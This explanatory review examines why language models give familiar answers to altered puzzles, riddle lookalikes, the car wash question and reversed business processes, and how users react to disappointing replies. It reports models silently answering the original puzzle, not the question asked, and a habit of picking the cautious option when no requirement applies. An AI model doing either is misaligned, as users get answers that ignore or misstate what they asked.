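Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also split the open models' reasoning into single steps and classified each one. Roughly half of the steps were sound. Another 25 to 35 percent reached a wrong conclusion, from either a true or a false premise. The most common faults in the premises were too little evidence for the conclusion and assumptions that the puzzle did not support. Fewer than 6 percent of steps reached a right conclusion from a wrong premise. The sample had only 50 chains of reasoning, and the automatic classifier agreed with human readers only 71 percent of the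 time.

The paper attributes most errors to "phantom recall", its term for reproducing a memorised solution that no longer fits. The step categories can't confirm this because they cover whether a premise is true and whether the conclusion follows, but not whether a step came from the original puzzle. An unsupported assumption, for example, might come from the original puzzle or be newly invented. The coding by Malek and colleagues is better evidence because their readers looked for the original directly.

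A stricter prompt helped a little. The researchers told the models to read the problem twice, list what it states, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points for the open models and by about 10 points for the commercial ones. Qwen, the best open model, still reached only 56 percent.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report a 30-point gain from "thinking" in ChatGPT, but they compare o3 with GPT-4o. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working through the puzzle before answering.

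### Questions that only look like riddles

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these experiments and compares them with people. It uses 30 pairs of questions, each made up of a genuine riddle and a lookalike. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer to "How is this possible?" is that his horse is called Sunday. In the lookalike, he rides out on Monday. The question is the same, but the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

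Nine models answered each question ten times. On average, they got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right and 50.7 percent of the lookalikes. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each to answer on paper. The adults did better on the lookalikes, getting 80.5 percent right, compared with 50.5 percent of the riddles. The researchers scored both groups generously. For the Monday question, they even accepted the reply that the horse was called Sunday, since a horse with that name can leave on a Monday.

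In 90.8 percent of the models' errors on the lookalikes, the model treated the question as if it had a trick. The participants did so on 63.3 percent of the genuine riddles but only 11.6 percent of the lookalikes, so they adjusted to the question much more than the models did.

Fascendini and colleagues then tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle's words and asking it to continue the text word for word. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly. The table includes only some of the nine models.

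| | Genuine riddles (%) | Lookalikes (%) | Completed from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Human participants | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

Models that had memorised more riddles were better at solving them, but this is weak evidence on its own because a more capable model may be better at both memorising and solving. Comparing results riddle by riddle is more convincing, since general ability would move a model's scores on a riddle and its lookalike in the same direction. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to answer the lookalike correctly.

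Two results in the table complicate the account. Qwen missed half of the lookalikes even though it completed only one riddle almost exactly (it closely paraphrased many others). It may have responded more to the style of a riddle, such as the closing "How is that possible?", than to a particular text, but Fascendini and colleagues did not retell the questions in a plainer style, so they can't tell which mattered more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86 percent of the lookalikes right, so memorising a riddle evidently does not always lead a model to repeat its answer.

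The study ran every model without its thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before replying, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The scores therefore describe quick answers from models available in early 2026. Many people use assistants with thinking mode on, and developers have since released newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is a reason to expect some newer models to do much better.

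### Could the model be correcting a mistake?

Someone who types out a famous puzzle with one number changed may have misremembered it. A helpful reader might then answer the puzzle the user seems to have had in mind. If the user did misremember, the answer to the original puzzle serves their intent and is not a miss.

Some of the edits do look like slips, such as typing 15 chameleons instead of 13. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also print a variant of a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and there is a three-in-four chance that two of them collide. The variant reads, "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction." The intended answer is that they never collide, but the sentence is so odd that a reader could easily take it for a garbled version of the original. All three of the model replies printed in the paper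 give the answer as three in four. Two of them don't mention that they have changed the question. The third includes its interpretation of the phrase, "randomly pick a direction", so a user who meant the sentence as written can object at once.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is sensible if nearly every question that sounds like a riddle contains one. They respond that it makes no difference what this is called, because the models still do not check whether this particular question needs a trick. This fairly describes the models' behaviour, but it leaves open what the person asking would have wanted.

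The human scores may support the literal reading less than they seem to. Participants took most of the lookalikes at face value, but most of them probably did not know the originals and so could not suspect a misquotation. They solved only half of the genuine riddles, and the researchers excluded the few answers where a participant had met the riddle before. A better comparison would use people who have memorised the riddles, as some of the models have. Such people might well answer "the horse is called Sunday" before they notice the word "Monday".

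The retold puzzles do not show which explanation is right either. A question about Spurs and Arsenal fans has no famous original, so a model can't treat it as a mistyped version of one or repeat the original's answer. Both explanations therefore predict that models will do better on the retold puzzles.

The replies give clearer evidence against the typing-error explanation. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken 300 kilograms for a typing error, it would have had no reason to note that a load of 290 kilograms was within the limit. The other user had added a plain statement that the farmer did not need to cross, and GPT-4o's plan for nine crossings does not correct that statement. In both cases the model had the altered detail available and still gave the familiar solution. The typing-error explanation remains possible for the chameleon puzzle.

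Even when a model sensibly guesses that the user made a mistake in the question, the user can end up worse off if the reply doesn't state that guess. The same problem arises when a reply assumes the user owns a pressure cooker they never mentioned. Saying "If you meant 13 chameleons, the answer is no" would help the user whether or not they had made a mistake.

### When the textbook version replaces the user's own

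Users may describe how something works in their organisation and ask an assistant for a summary or a diagram, which is an ordinary task. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested a task of this kind with business process models, which are formal maps of the steps in a procedure and their order. Companies handle orders and complaints in broadly similar ways, so the usual sequence will have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

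The researchers took four standard processes, including a sales order and a booking system, and made two altered versions of each, one with the steps in reverse order and one with the step names shuffled. The reversed sales order begins with a confirmation to the customer and ends with the customer's first question about a product. Ten language models drew up a process model from a written description and, in a separate task, from a summary of an event log, which records the order in which steps took place. The researchers then measured whether each result most resembled the standard, reversed or shuffled process.

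Ten models each attempted two altered versions of four processes, making 80 attempts for each type of input. In 27 of the attempts from written descriptions and 20 of those from event logs, the result most resembled the standard process, which the model had not been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average similarity score for the standard descriptions, 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but it scored only 0.33 for the reversed descriptions and 0.11 for the shuffled ones. o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.53 for the standard descriptions, 0.64 for the reversed and 0.50 for the shuffled, so a model that handles the usual process well can still be a poor choice for an unusual one. These scores are for models available in mid-2025.

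This result extends the puzzle findings in one respect. With the riddles, the models may have been repeating a famous text word for word, but here they fell back on the usual order of events, much as the counter-top advice about butter follows the usual recipe. The typing-error objection still applies, at least to the written descriptions. An employee who received a sales process that ended with the customer's first inquiry would probably ask whether the steps had been reversed by mistake. A log is harder to dismiss as badly written because it records what happened, which may be one reason the models followed the logs more often.

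Kourani and colleagues repeated the experiment with an added instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely fully on the input, which removed most of the justification for correcting the user. Results that reverted to the standard process fell from 27 to 13 for descriptions and from 20 to 10 for logs, so users could have prevented about half of the reversions by adding this instruction.

Stopping the model from drawing the standard process did not always produce the right one. When o4-mini worked from the reversed booking description, its first result had a similarity of 0.66 to the standard process and 0.15 to the reversed one. With the strict instruction, the similarity to the standard process dropped to 0.17, but the similarity to the reversed process rose only to 0.19.

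## Why does the familiar answer win?

Every altered puzzle has a famous original that a model might be repeating, but a question that spread online in February 2026 had none. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask, "Should I walk or drive?" They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Within days, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) put the question to each model ten times. Five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. The usual reasons given for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. A survey company asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5 percent chose driving.

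Correct answers sometimes came with the wrong reason. In a first trial, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

### How distance affects the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models leaned toward each answer. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After each question they added the word "Final:" and read off the probability that the model would continue with "walk" or "drive", without letting it write anything. The score is

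s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score s favours walking, and e^s gives the odds of walking over driving. Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 on the car wash question, which means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, or a 90 percent chance if the model has to pick one of the two words. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, averaged −2.4, which is about 11 to 1 for driving.

The researchers tested seven models on three errands, each worded in six ways. The errands were trips to a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away, and a tyre shop 80 metres away for someone with a flat tyre. Six of the models preferred walking for every version of the car wash question, and those six answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly across the three errands. The tyre question is a doubtful test because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Without it, the six models got 3 of 72 right.

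GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, with 16 of 18 correct. Its success may depend on how the researchers asked, because the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, which required it to give its reasoning.

Li and colleagues then moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. If the need for the car settled the question, distance would not matter to the car wash score, which would stay below zero throughout. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

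s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Depending on the model, δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Qwen3-32B, for example, began to favour driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee. Driving is the right answer for a car wash 2 kilometres away, but the model apparently chose it because that is a long walk. GPT-OSS-120B has the same kind of curve. It barely prefers walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift makes it favour driving at every distance.

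The researchers also edited the original prompts to see which words mattered. They replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer phrase ("not far from my home", "take care of something") or a contrary one ("100km away from my home", "buy a coffee"). Every edit to the distance moved every model toward driving. Edits to the goal generally had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. In the six models that preferred walking, changing the distance had 9 to 38 times the effect of changing the goal when the new phrases were contrary, but only 1.2 to 19 times when they were vague. The distance evidently matters more than the goal, but these edits can't establish how much more. Li and colleagues treat the result as qualitative because moving the car wash 100 kilometres away is a far more drastic edit than changing the goal to buying a coffee.

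The edited prompts also raise a doubt about the coffee-shop comparison. Changing the errand to wanting a coffee had little effect when the prompt still mentioned a car wash. The coffee-shop prompts, which changed both the errand and the destination, had a larger effect. Some of the gap between the curves may therefore come from an association between "car wash" and driving, rather than from an inference about where the car has to be.

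### Four explanations

Researchers and commentators have offered four main explanations for such answers, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What the model does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reproduces a stored answer or solution | It fails on the famous wording and does better when the question is retold |
| Shortcut | Lets a prominent detail, such as a short distance, decide | Its answer follows that detail even when the detail is irrelevant |
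| Missed requirement | Does not work out, or does not use, something the task needs | Stating the requirement corrects the answer |
| Ambiguity | Chooses a reasonable reading that the user did not intend | Facts that rule out that reading correct the answer |

Recall fits the failures on altered puzzles well, because models copied steps from the original solutions and did better on retold versions. It does not explain the first car wash failures, because there was no well-known answer to repeat at the time. Since then, recall should have favoured the correct answer, driving. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models have learned the question from Reddit and that the trick no longer works. Even if she is right, models that have learned one question may still fail similar ones. In July 2026, Li and colleagues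 asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average they chose driving only 46 percent of the time.

The shortcut explanation fits the distance results better. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider set of everyday questions. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent as they weakened the misleading detail, for example by replacing "50 meters from my front door" with "about 2 miles away."

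### When the user redefines π

Redefining a constant tests recall more directly, because the prompt openly contradicts something the model has learned. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues told 18 models to use new values for 15 constants (*Pitfalls of Scale*, February 2025). For example, they redefined π as 4.5, 500 or −10, or swapped it for another constant, then asked for its first digit, for π multiplied by 3, or for the Earth's surface area. They called a reply "anchored" if it gave an answer that was correct before the redefinition but wrong after it.

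They concluded that larger models anchor more. On the hardest questions, when one constant was swapped for a very different one, anchored replies rose from 20 percent for the smallest Llama model to 53 percent for the largest, and from 27 to 73 percent for Mistral. The pattern is less clear on simpler calculations, such as π multiplied by 3. With the same kind of swap, anchoring rose from 13 to 47 percent for Mistral but fell from 27 to 7 percent for Llama. Each percentage covers 15 constants, so a single reply changes it by almost 7 points.

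Part of the trend on hard questions may come from the definition of anchoring. A small model that can't work out the Earth's surface area has no correct answer to fall back on, so its reply can't count as anchored. The question is also debatable, since redefining π does not change the Earth's size. A model that gives the real surface area may be ignoring the instruction, or it may have reasonably applied the new value only to the symbol.

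These models are now old, and later evidence from a related task conflicts with their results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on prompts containing a single source that contradicted their stored knowledge. Four followed the source in at least 94 percent of cases, even when their certainty about the stored fact was high. The study did not test redefined constants, but its results make a general preference for stored facts seem unlikely.

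### Is the question ambiguous?

IBM's article quotes a social media user who called the car wash question a "stupid and unclear example." The complaint has some merit, because people who ask whether to walk usually think walking would work, so a reader might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which would make sense if the car were already there. More than a quarter of the people surveyed also chose walking, though some may have answered too quickly.

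If this reading caused most of the failures, telling the model where the car is should prevent them. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each version of the prompt 20 times. The model never chose driving when it received only the question, but it did so 6 times when the prompt added that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the errors, but most persisted after Jo ruled it out. Around 70 percent of the wrong replies across the experiment treated the question as one about distance, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

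### Knowing the requirement and using it

A model that misses the requirement may lack the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash, or may have it and not use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had it. When Jo followed a wrong answer to the bare question with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. That follow-up is a strong hint, but the model could hardly have used it without the knowledge of why walking was a problem. In about a tenth of the failures across the experiment, the model had already stated that the car needed to be there before recommending walking.

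Another change to the prompt helped far more than mentioning the driveway. Jo told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, and it chose driving in 17 of 20 runs. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and as getting the person there in the other three. Writing down that the car had to be there seems to have led the model to account for it, but Jo did not control what the model wrote, so this is a correlation within the 20 runs.

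The benefit can disappear in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same four-part instruction, used alone, worked in all 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked in 0 percent of runs inside one version of a longer prompt from a real product, and in 30 percent inside another version.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for unused knowledge in a wider range of tasks. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included distracting numbers in them. Models sometimes recognised the problem and completed the task anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models got more than 90 percent right. But the models had already shown that they recognised the problem in these cases, so the result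 does not establish what a model knows when its reply never mentions the problem.

Li and colleagues tested models on 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit changes whether a requirement applies. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch, which calls for a vehicle, or a lamp, which a person can carry. They also tried adding a clause to the couch question saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length, clauses like this raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. The gain was at most 7 points for seven of the ten models, but most of those seven had little room to improve.

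The models also made the opposite mistake. When the requirement did not apply, as with the lamp, they still answered as if it did in 12 to 39 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for human raters. A distance shortcut or a missed requirement would not produce this error, because either would lead a model to recommend walking, which is correct here. Some models seem to have a competing habit of choosing the more cautious option. A model that recommends driving to the car wash may therefore also be following a habit, which only the paired question would reveal.

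### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers distinguish knowledge stored in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, from information in the prompt. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) cites studies showing that models often ignore prompt information that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two internal causes identified in earlier experiments. Attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, can fail to retain what the prompt provided. Feed-forward layers, another component of the model, can overwrite it with stored knowledge.

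Changing these components can change the answer. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied how models that take both images and text respond to images that contradict familiar facts. In one model, strengthening the heads that favoured stored knowledge and weakening those that favoured the image raised the share of answers matching stored knowledge to 74 percent.

However, the heads are not a simple switch between memory and prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that heads specialise by subject, especially in larger models. But *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) cites work in which changes to heads had similar effects across different kinds of fact and prompt wordings.

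These experiments resemble the redefined constants, and perhaps the reversed sales process, more than the car wash question. Nothing in the car wash prompt contradicts what the model has learned. The model has already learned the requirement and has to apply it without a reminder.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a hidden requirement applied to a question. The probe was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models. This fits their claim that the models represent the requirement without reliably using it. But questions with and without a requirement also differ in wording, and the probe may have detected that difference.

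They then tested whether this activity affects the answer. They ran a version of each question that stated the requirement, copied the model's internal activity at one layer, and inserted it while the model processed the original question. In Qwen, the average score in favour of the correct answer rose from 1.4 to 7.8, on the same logarithmic scale as the walking score. In GPT-OSS, it hardly changed. The Qwen result is causal evidence that the activity affects the answer, but Qwen's average already favoured the correct answer, so the procedure may have strengthened right answers as well as correcting wrong ones. GPT-OSS may fail to use the information, or changing a single layer may not have been enough.

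A small experiment suggests that the preference for walking can form before the answer appears. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used a second model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, the second model detected "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 17 percent of the time on unrelated texts. It also detected "walk" in 5 of the 6 replies that went on to recommend driving, so Qwen may have started with the usual answer and then overridden it. The method is fragile, though. Even when the activity included the recommendation itself, the second model identified "walk" in 11 of 16 replies when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked openly what the answer would be.

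### Longer reasoning and newer models

IBM's Chris Hay attributes the failures mainly to smaller models and to models with their thinking mode switched off. Some results support him. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 chose driving in eight of ten runs and the non-reasoning version in none. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro never chose driving.

In Jo's experiment, when replies were given enough space, Qwen3-8B wrongly recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of sampled replies, depending on the prompt, whether or not thinking was on. Thinking helped a little, since 9 of the 10 correct replies came from that mode. With a smaller allowance, thinking had appeared to reduce wrong answers considerably, but many of those replies had run out of space before the model reached a recommendation.

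Li, Krishnan and Padman found that varying the thinking allowance of four larger models between 256 and 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) made almost no difference. They also report that thinking mode led these models to apply requirements almost everywhere, so they were right in at most 22 percent of cases where the requirement was absent. That figure is doubtful because they relied on a single model as judge. In *The Model Says Walk*, when the researchers told a model judge about the requirement, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the requirement did not apply.

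Some newer models handle questions like the car wash well. On 16 new questions where an object has to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time in July 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 96 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 was right in only 47 percent, so not all recent models answer these questions reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 also chose the cautious option in 18 percent of runs where none of the hidden requirements applied.

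Models still often fail on harder questions. On the impossible requests, the two best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, avoided the trap 54.8 and 45.5 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues chose and rewrote these requests to make a strong model fail, so ordinary users should see such failures less often. Telling models to check whether a task was feasible improved the scores, but every request in the test was impossible, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored well. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, using pairs in which the requirement applied only half the time. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, of about 4 points.

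## What do users point to when a reply misses?

Researchers decided in advance which answers were right in the puzzle and car wash experiments, but in ordinary use the person who made the request has to judge the reply, and may object to things no researcher thought to test. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to pick out replies from their own conversations that had disappointed them and explain why.

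The data dates from 2023, and nearly every conversation used GPT-3.5. The researchers removed the four that used GPT-4. They expect the proportions to change as models improve, even if the kinds of complaint stay the same.

### Seven kinds of complaint

Before recruiting participants, Kim and colleagues compiled a list of complaints from papers on the limitations of language models. They found 866 papers after removing duplicates and kept the 59 that described problems a user could meet in a reply. They drew 19 problems from these papers and grouped them into seven categories. The table shows how often participants later chose each category and how severe they rated the problem, from 1 (a little dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely dissatisfied).

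| Category | What is wrong with the reply | Times chosen | Share of choices (%) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent understanding | It does not reflect the user's intent, instruction or context | 168 | 32.2 | 5.56 |
| Depth and originality | It is too general, unoriginal or thin | 107 | 20.5 | 5.09 |
| Format and attitude | Its tone, length or structure is wrong | 106 | 20.3 | 6.14 |
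| Accuracy | It is false, outdated or inconsistent | 83 | 15.9 | 6.52 |
| Transparency | Its reasoning or criteria are hard to understand | 27 | 5.2 | 4.81 |
| Refusal | It avoids answering | 27 | 5.2 | 6.37 |
| Ethics and integrity | It is unlawful, harmful or biased | 4 | 0.8 | 6.25 |

The first category does not cover every miss. A recipe that needs an oven the user doesn't have and a recipe too vague to cook from both fail the user, but a participant could reasonably file the vague one under depth. The categories also overlap. The researchers list a disappointing tone under both intent and format, so two people with the same complaint could choose different categories.

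### How people submitted their conversations

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each looked through the past 30 days of their ChatGPT history for conversations where they had wanted practical help, such as a translation or some code, and had been dissatisfied with a reply. They shared the conversation and selected the replies at fault. For each reply, they chose one or more categories, rated the severity of each, and explained the problem in their own words. They then identified any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem and rated how well it had worked.

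A total of 107 people submitted 511 replies from 307 conversations. Filtering left 377 replies from 94 people and 249 conversations. The researchers removed conversations that were too old, poorly remembered or held for fun, along with one participant whose answers contradicted each other. The exclusions they list account for at most 41 of the 58 lost conversations.

They also removed seven replies because they could not understand why the user was dissatisfied. This sensibly guards against careless submissions, but it could also discard real misses. For example, a baker might need the butter to stay solid but not say so in either the prompt or the explanation. Their complaint about being told to melt it would then look unreasonable to anyone else.

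### What the counts can tell us

Participants could choose more than one fault per reply, and they made 522 choices for 377 replies. Intent accounted for 32 percent of those choices and was a problem in 168 of the replies, or about 45 percent. Participants submitted only replies they disliked, so neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT missed their intent.

Intent may lead partly because the researchers worded the category so broadly. "Intent, instruction, or context" covers almost anything that can disappoint a user. An invented book in a reading list, for example, is inaccurate, but it also isn't what the user asked for. Participants often chose intent alongside other categories, including for more than half of the complaints about transparency. They had also read the category descriptions before searching their histories, which could have made matching complaints easier to find or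 remember.

Payment gave participants another reason to find fault. They earned £6 for two conversations with at least one dissatisfying reply each, £0.75 for each additional reply, and £1.50 for each additional conversation, up to five in all. Some complaints may therefore be minor ones that users would otherwise have forgotten. Participants submitted 4.78 replies on average, with a standard deviation of 5.61, so a few people must have submitted many more than the rest. Intent still came first when Kim and colleagues gave every participant equal weight, at an average of 47 percent of a person's dissatisfying replies, so those few people did not produce its lead.

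The severity ratings are less conclusive than the ranking suggests. Accuracy scored almost a point higher than intent, but the paper reports only one statistically significant difference between a pair of categories, accuracy and depth. Inaccuracy may feel worse because users can often see at once that a reply is off target and ask again, but may discover a false statement only after relying on it. The study did not test this explanation, and participants rated their dissatisfaction from memory, up to a month later.

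Users may sometimes report a factual error as a misunderstanding of their intent, or the reverse. The researchers moved 11 complaints to a different category because the explanation did not fit the category the participant had chosen. Only five of these moved between intent and accuracy, three from intent to accuracy and two the other way.

### Which details gave the miss away

The study provides less evidence about which details alerted users. It counts complaints in each of the seven categories but not for each of the 19 problems within them, so it cannot show how many of the 168 intent complaints involved an ignored instruction or the wrong context. The examples of each problem come from the papers in the review. In one paper, ChatGPT suggested medical steps that were unnecessary in the context, and in another it took sarcasm literally.

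The paper quotes only one participant's explanation. This person ended the conversation because they "felt like there was no common understanding" and did not want to explain themselves beyond the original prompt. In Clark and Brennan's terms, grounding had failed. But the participant was judging the whole exchange and did not identify the words in the reply that led to this judgment.

The participants' next messages are more informative, since someone who writes "make it shorter" has evidently noticed the length. Kim and colleagues found that the largest group, 122 messages, gave more detailed or more direct instructions. Another 53 pointed out a mistake, 40 added a condition about format, 26 supplied background, 13 gave the correct answer or a hint, and 11 added a condition about tone.

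Those last two groups are hard to interpret because the user may be repeating a limit that the model ignored or stating one for the first time. In an example from the paper, someone who dislikes a suggested dinner menu asks for a healthy one with tomatoes, or explains that a guest is coming. If the user had the guest in mind all along, the first menu missed their intent, even though the model had not overlooked anything in the message. A participant could say the model failed to understand their intent whether it ignored a stated limit or was never told about it.

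### What users did next

In about a third of cases, users did nothing further about the problem, and some ended the conversation there. This was common after refusals and after replies whose reasoning they could not follow. The table shows what users did and how effective they found it on a scale from 1 to 10. One message could include several tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Times used | Mean effectiveness |
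|---|---|---|---|
| Make the request more specific | "Make it casual" | 183 | 6.04 |
| Point out or query an error | "Are you sure?" | 73 | 4.19 |
| Repeat the request | The same prompt again, or "another" | 45 | 4.04 |
| Change the task | Ask for 2021 figures when the latest are unavailable | 12 | 5.17 |
| Do nothing further | End the conversation | 164 | not rated |

Being more specific worked best among the common tactics, but users chose tactics to suit the problem. They mostly pointed out errors when a reply was inaccurate, and gave more specific instructions when the format was wrong or the model had misunderstood them. Being more specific may therefore have scored higher partly because users did it for easier problems, since a model can easily shorten a text but may be unable to supply a fact missing from its training data. Conditions about format, such as a request for a list, had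 a mean score of 6.45, compared with 3.06 for asking for "more" or "another".

The study's best-known figure needs correcting. According to the abstract, 72 percent of dissatisfaction remained unresolved "even when using tactics." In the results section, however, 72 percent is the share of *all* dissatisfactions that remained unresolved, including those where the user tried nothing. The same section also states that users tried a tactic in 66 percent of cases and that tactics resolved 58 percent of dissatisfactions. These numbers do not fit together:

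0.66 × 0.58 ≈ 0.38

0.66 × 0.42 ≈ 0.28

Most dissatisfactions remained unresolved, whether the share was 62 or 72 percent. If tactics succeeded 58 percent of the time, users resolved 38 percent of all dissatisfactions and 62 percent remained. If 72 percent remained, tactics must have succeeded only 42 percent of the time, and the 58 percent is their failure rate. Tactics therefore failed in either 42 or 58 percent of cases, not 72 percent.

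The figures for the most successful tactic, being more specific, are also inconsistent. The results section gives a success rate of 67 percent, but the discussion gives a failure rate of about 42 percent, which would mean a success rate of about 58 percent.

### Do less knowledgeable users notice different things?

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of how language models work on a seven-point scale, then compared those who chose 1 to 3 with those who chose 5 to 7. According to the abstract, users with low knowledge tend to have more complaints about accuracy, but in the results, users with high knowledge had more.

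| Share of complaints (%) | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 29.6 | 31.6 |
| Depth and originality | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| Format and attitude | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Accuracy | 11.8 | 17.4 |
| Refusal | 8.6 | 3.9 |

The introduction correctly reports that low-knowledge users more often found replies too general and unoriginal. The researchers suggest that these users expected too much creativity after reading enthusiastic news stories, but the study did not measure expectations.

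The groups may differ in their accuracy complaints for at least two reasons. People who know that models invent facts may check replies more carefully and so find more errors. They may also give the model harder factual work, where it makes more errors. Participants could report only what they had noticed, so replies that drew few accuracy complaints were not necessarily accurate. The groups hardly differed on intent, perhaps because users need no technical knowledge to tell when a reply isn't what they wanted.

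High-knowledge users pointed out errors in 19 percent of their responses. The figure was only 6 percent for low-knowledge users, which fits with their having complained less about accuracy. Low-knowledge users repeated the request more often (15 percent against 6) and found it much less effective, with a mean score of 2.4 against 5.1.

The paper also concludes that low-knowledge users gave up more often, in 39 percent of cases compared with 31 percent. But when each participant has equal weight, low-knowledge users gave up slightly less often, at 44 percent compared with 47 percent. A few low-knowledge participants who gave up repeatedly could have produced the original difference.

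### Complaints in complete chat histories

Asking people for dissatisfying replies encourages them to look for faults, a problem that complete chat histories avoid. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a US university, covering 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Each student received $10 regardless of what the history contained, so nobody earned more by finding faults. However, a complaint appears in these histories only if the student typed it.

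Some of these complaints include little detail. One student wrote, "You're wrong, fix it immediately," without saying what was wrong. In a more informative exchange, ChatGPT apologised, told the student "You are correct," and changed the mean of a set of scores from 11 to about 12.167. The apology suggests that the student had challenged the figure, which, unlike a missed intent, anyone can check with a calculator.

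Complaints may also come disproportionately from users who continue using the model. Ammari and colleagues tested how well the content of a student's messages in one week predicted their use of ChatGPT the next. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of heavier use, while rephrasing or correcting a prompt after a misunderstanding predicted lighter use. They conclude that students find it rewarding when the model acknowledges and fixes a mistake. But ChatGPT often apologizes after a user objects, so the students who received apologies may also have been those who were already checking replies closely and working hard with the tool. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a busy period of coursework could affect both weeks. The sample of 36 students is also small for an analysis with dozens of message types.

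### Checks a user can run

A fluent reply that ignores a limit may seem fine to the user. The user can test it by changing the detail that should decide the answer and asking again. For example, a baker who asked how to soften cold butter in twenty minutes could change the time to three hours. If both replies recommend leaving the butter on the counter for an hour or two, the advice probably did not depend on the deadline. It is better to ask the second question in a new conversation, because in the old one the model's input would include its first answer, and the edit could hint that something was wrong with it.

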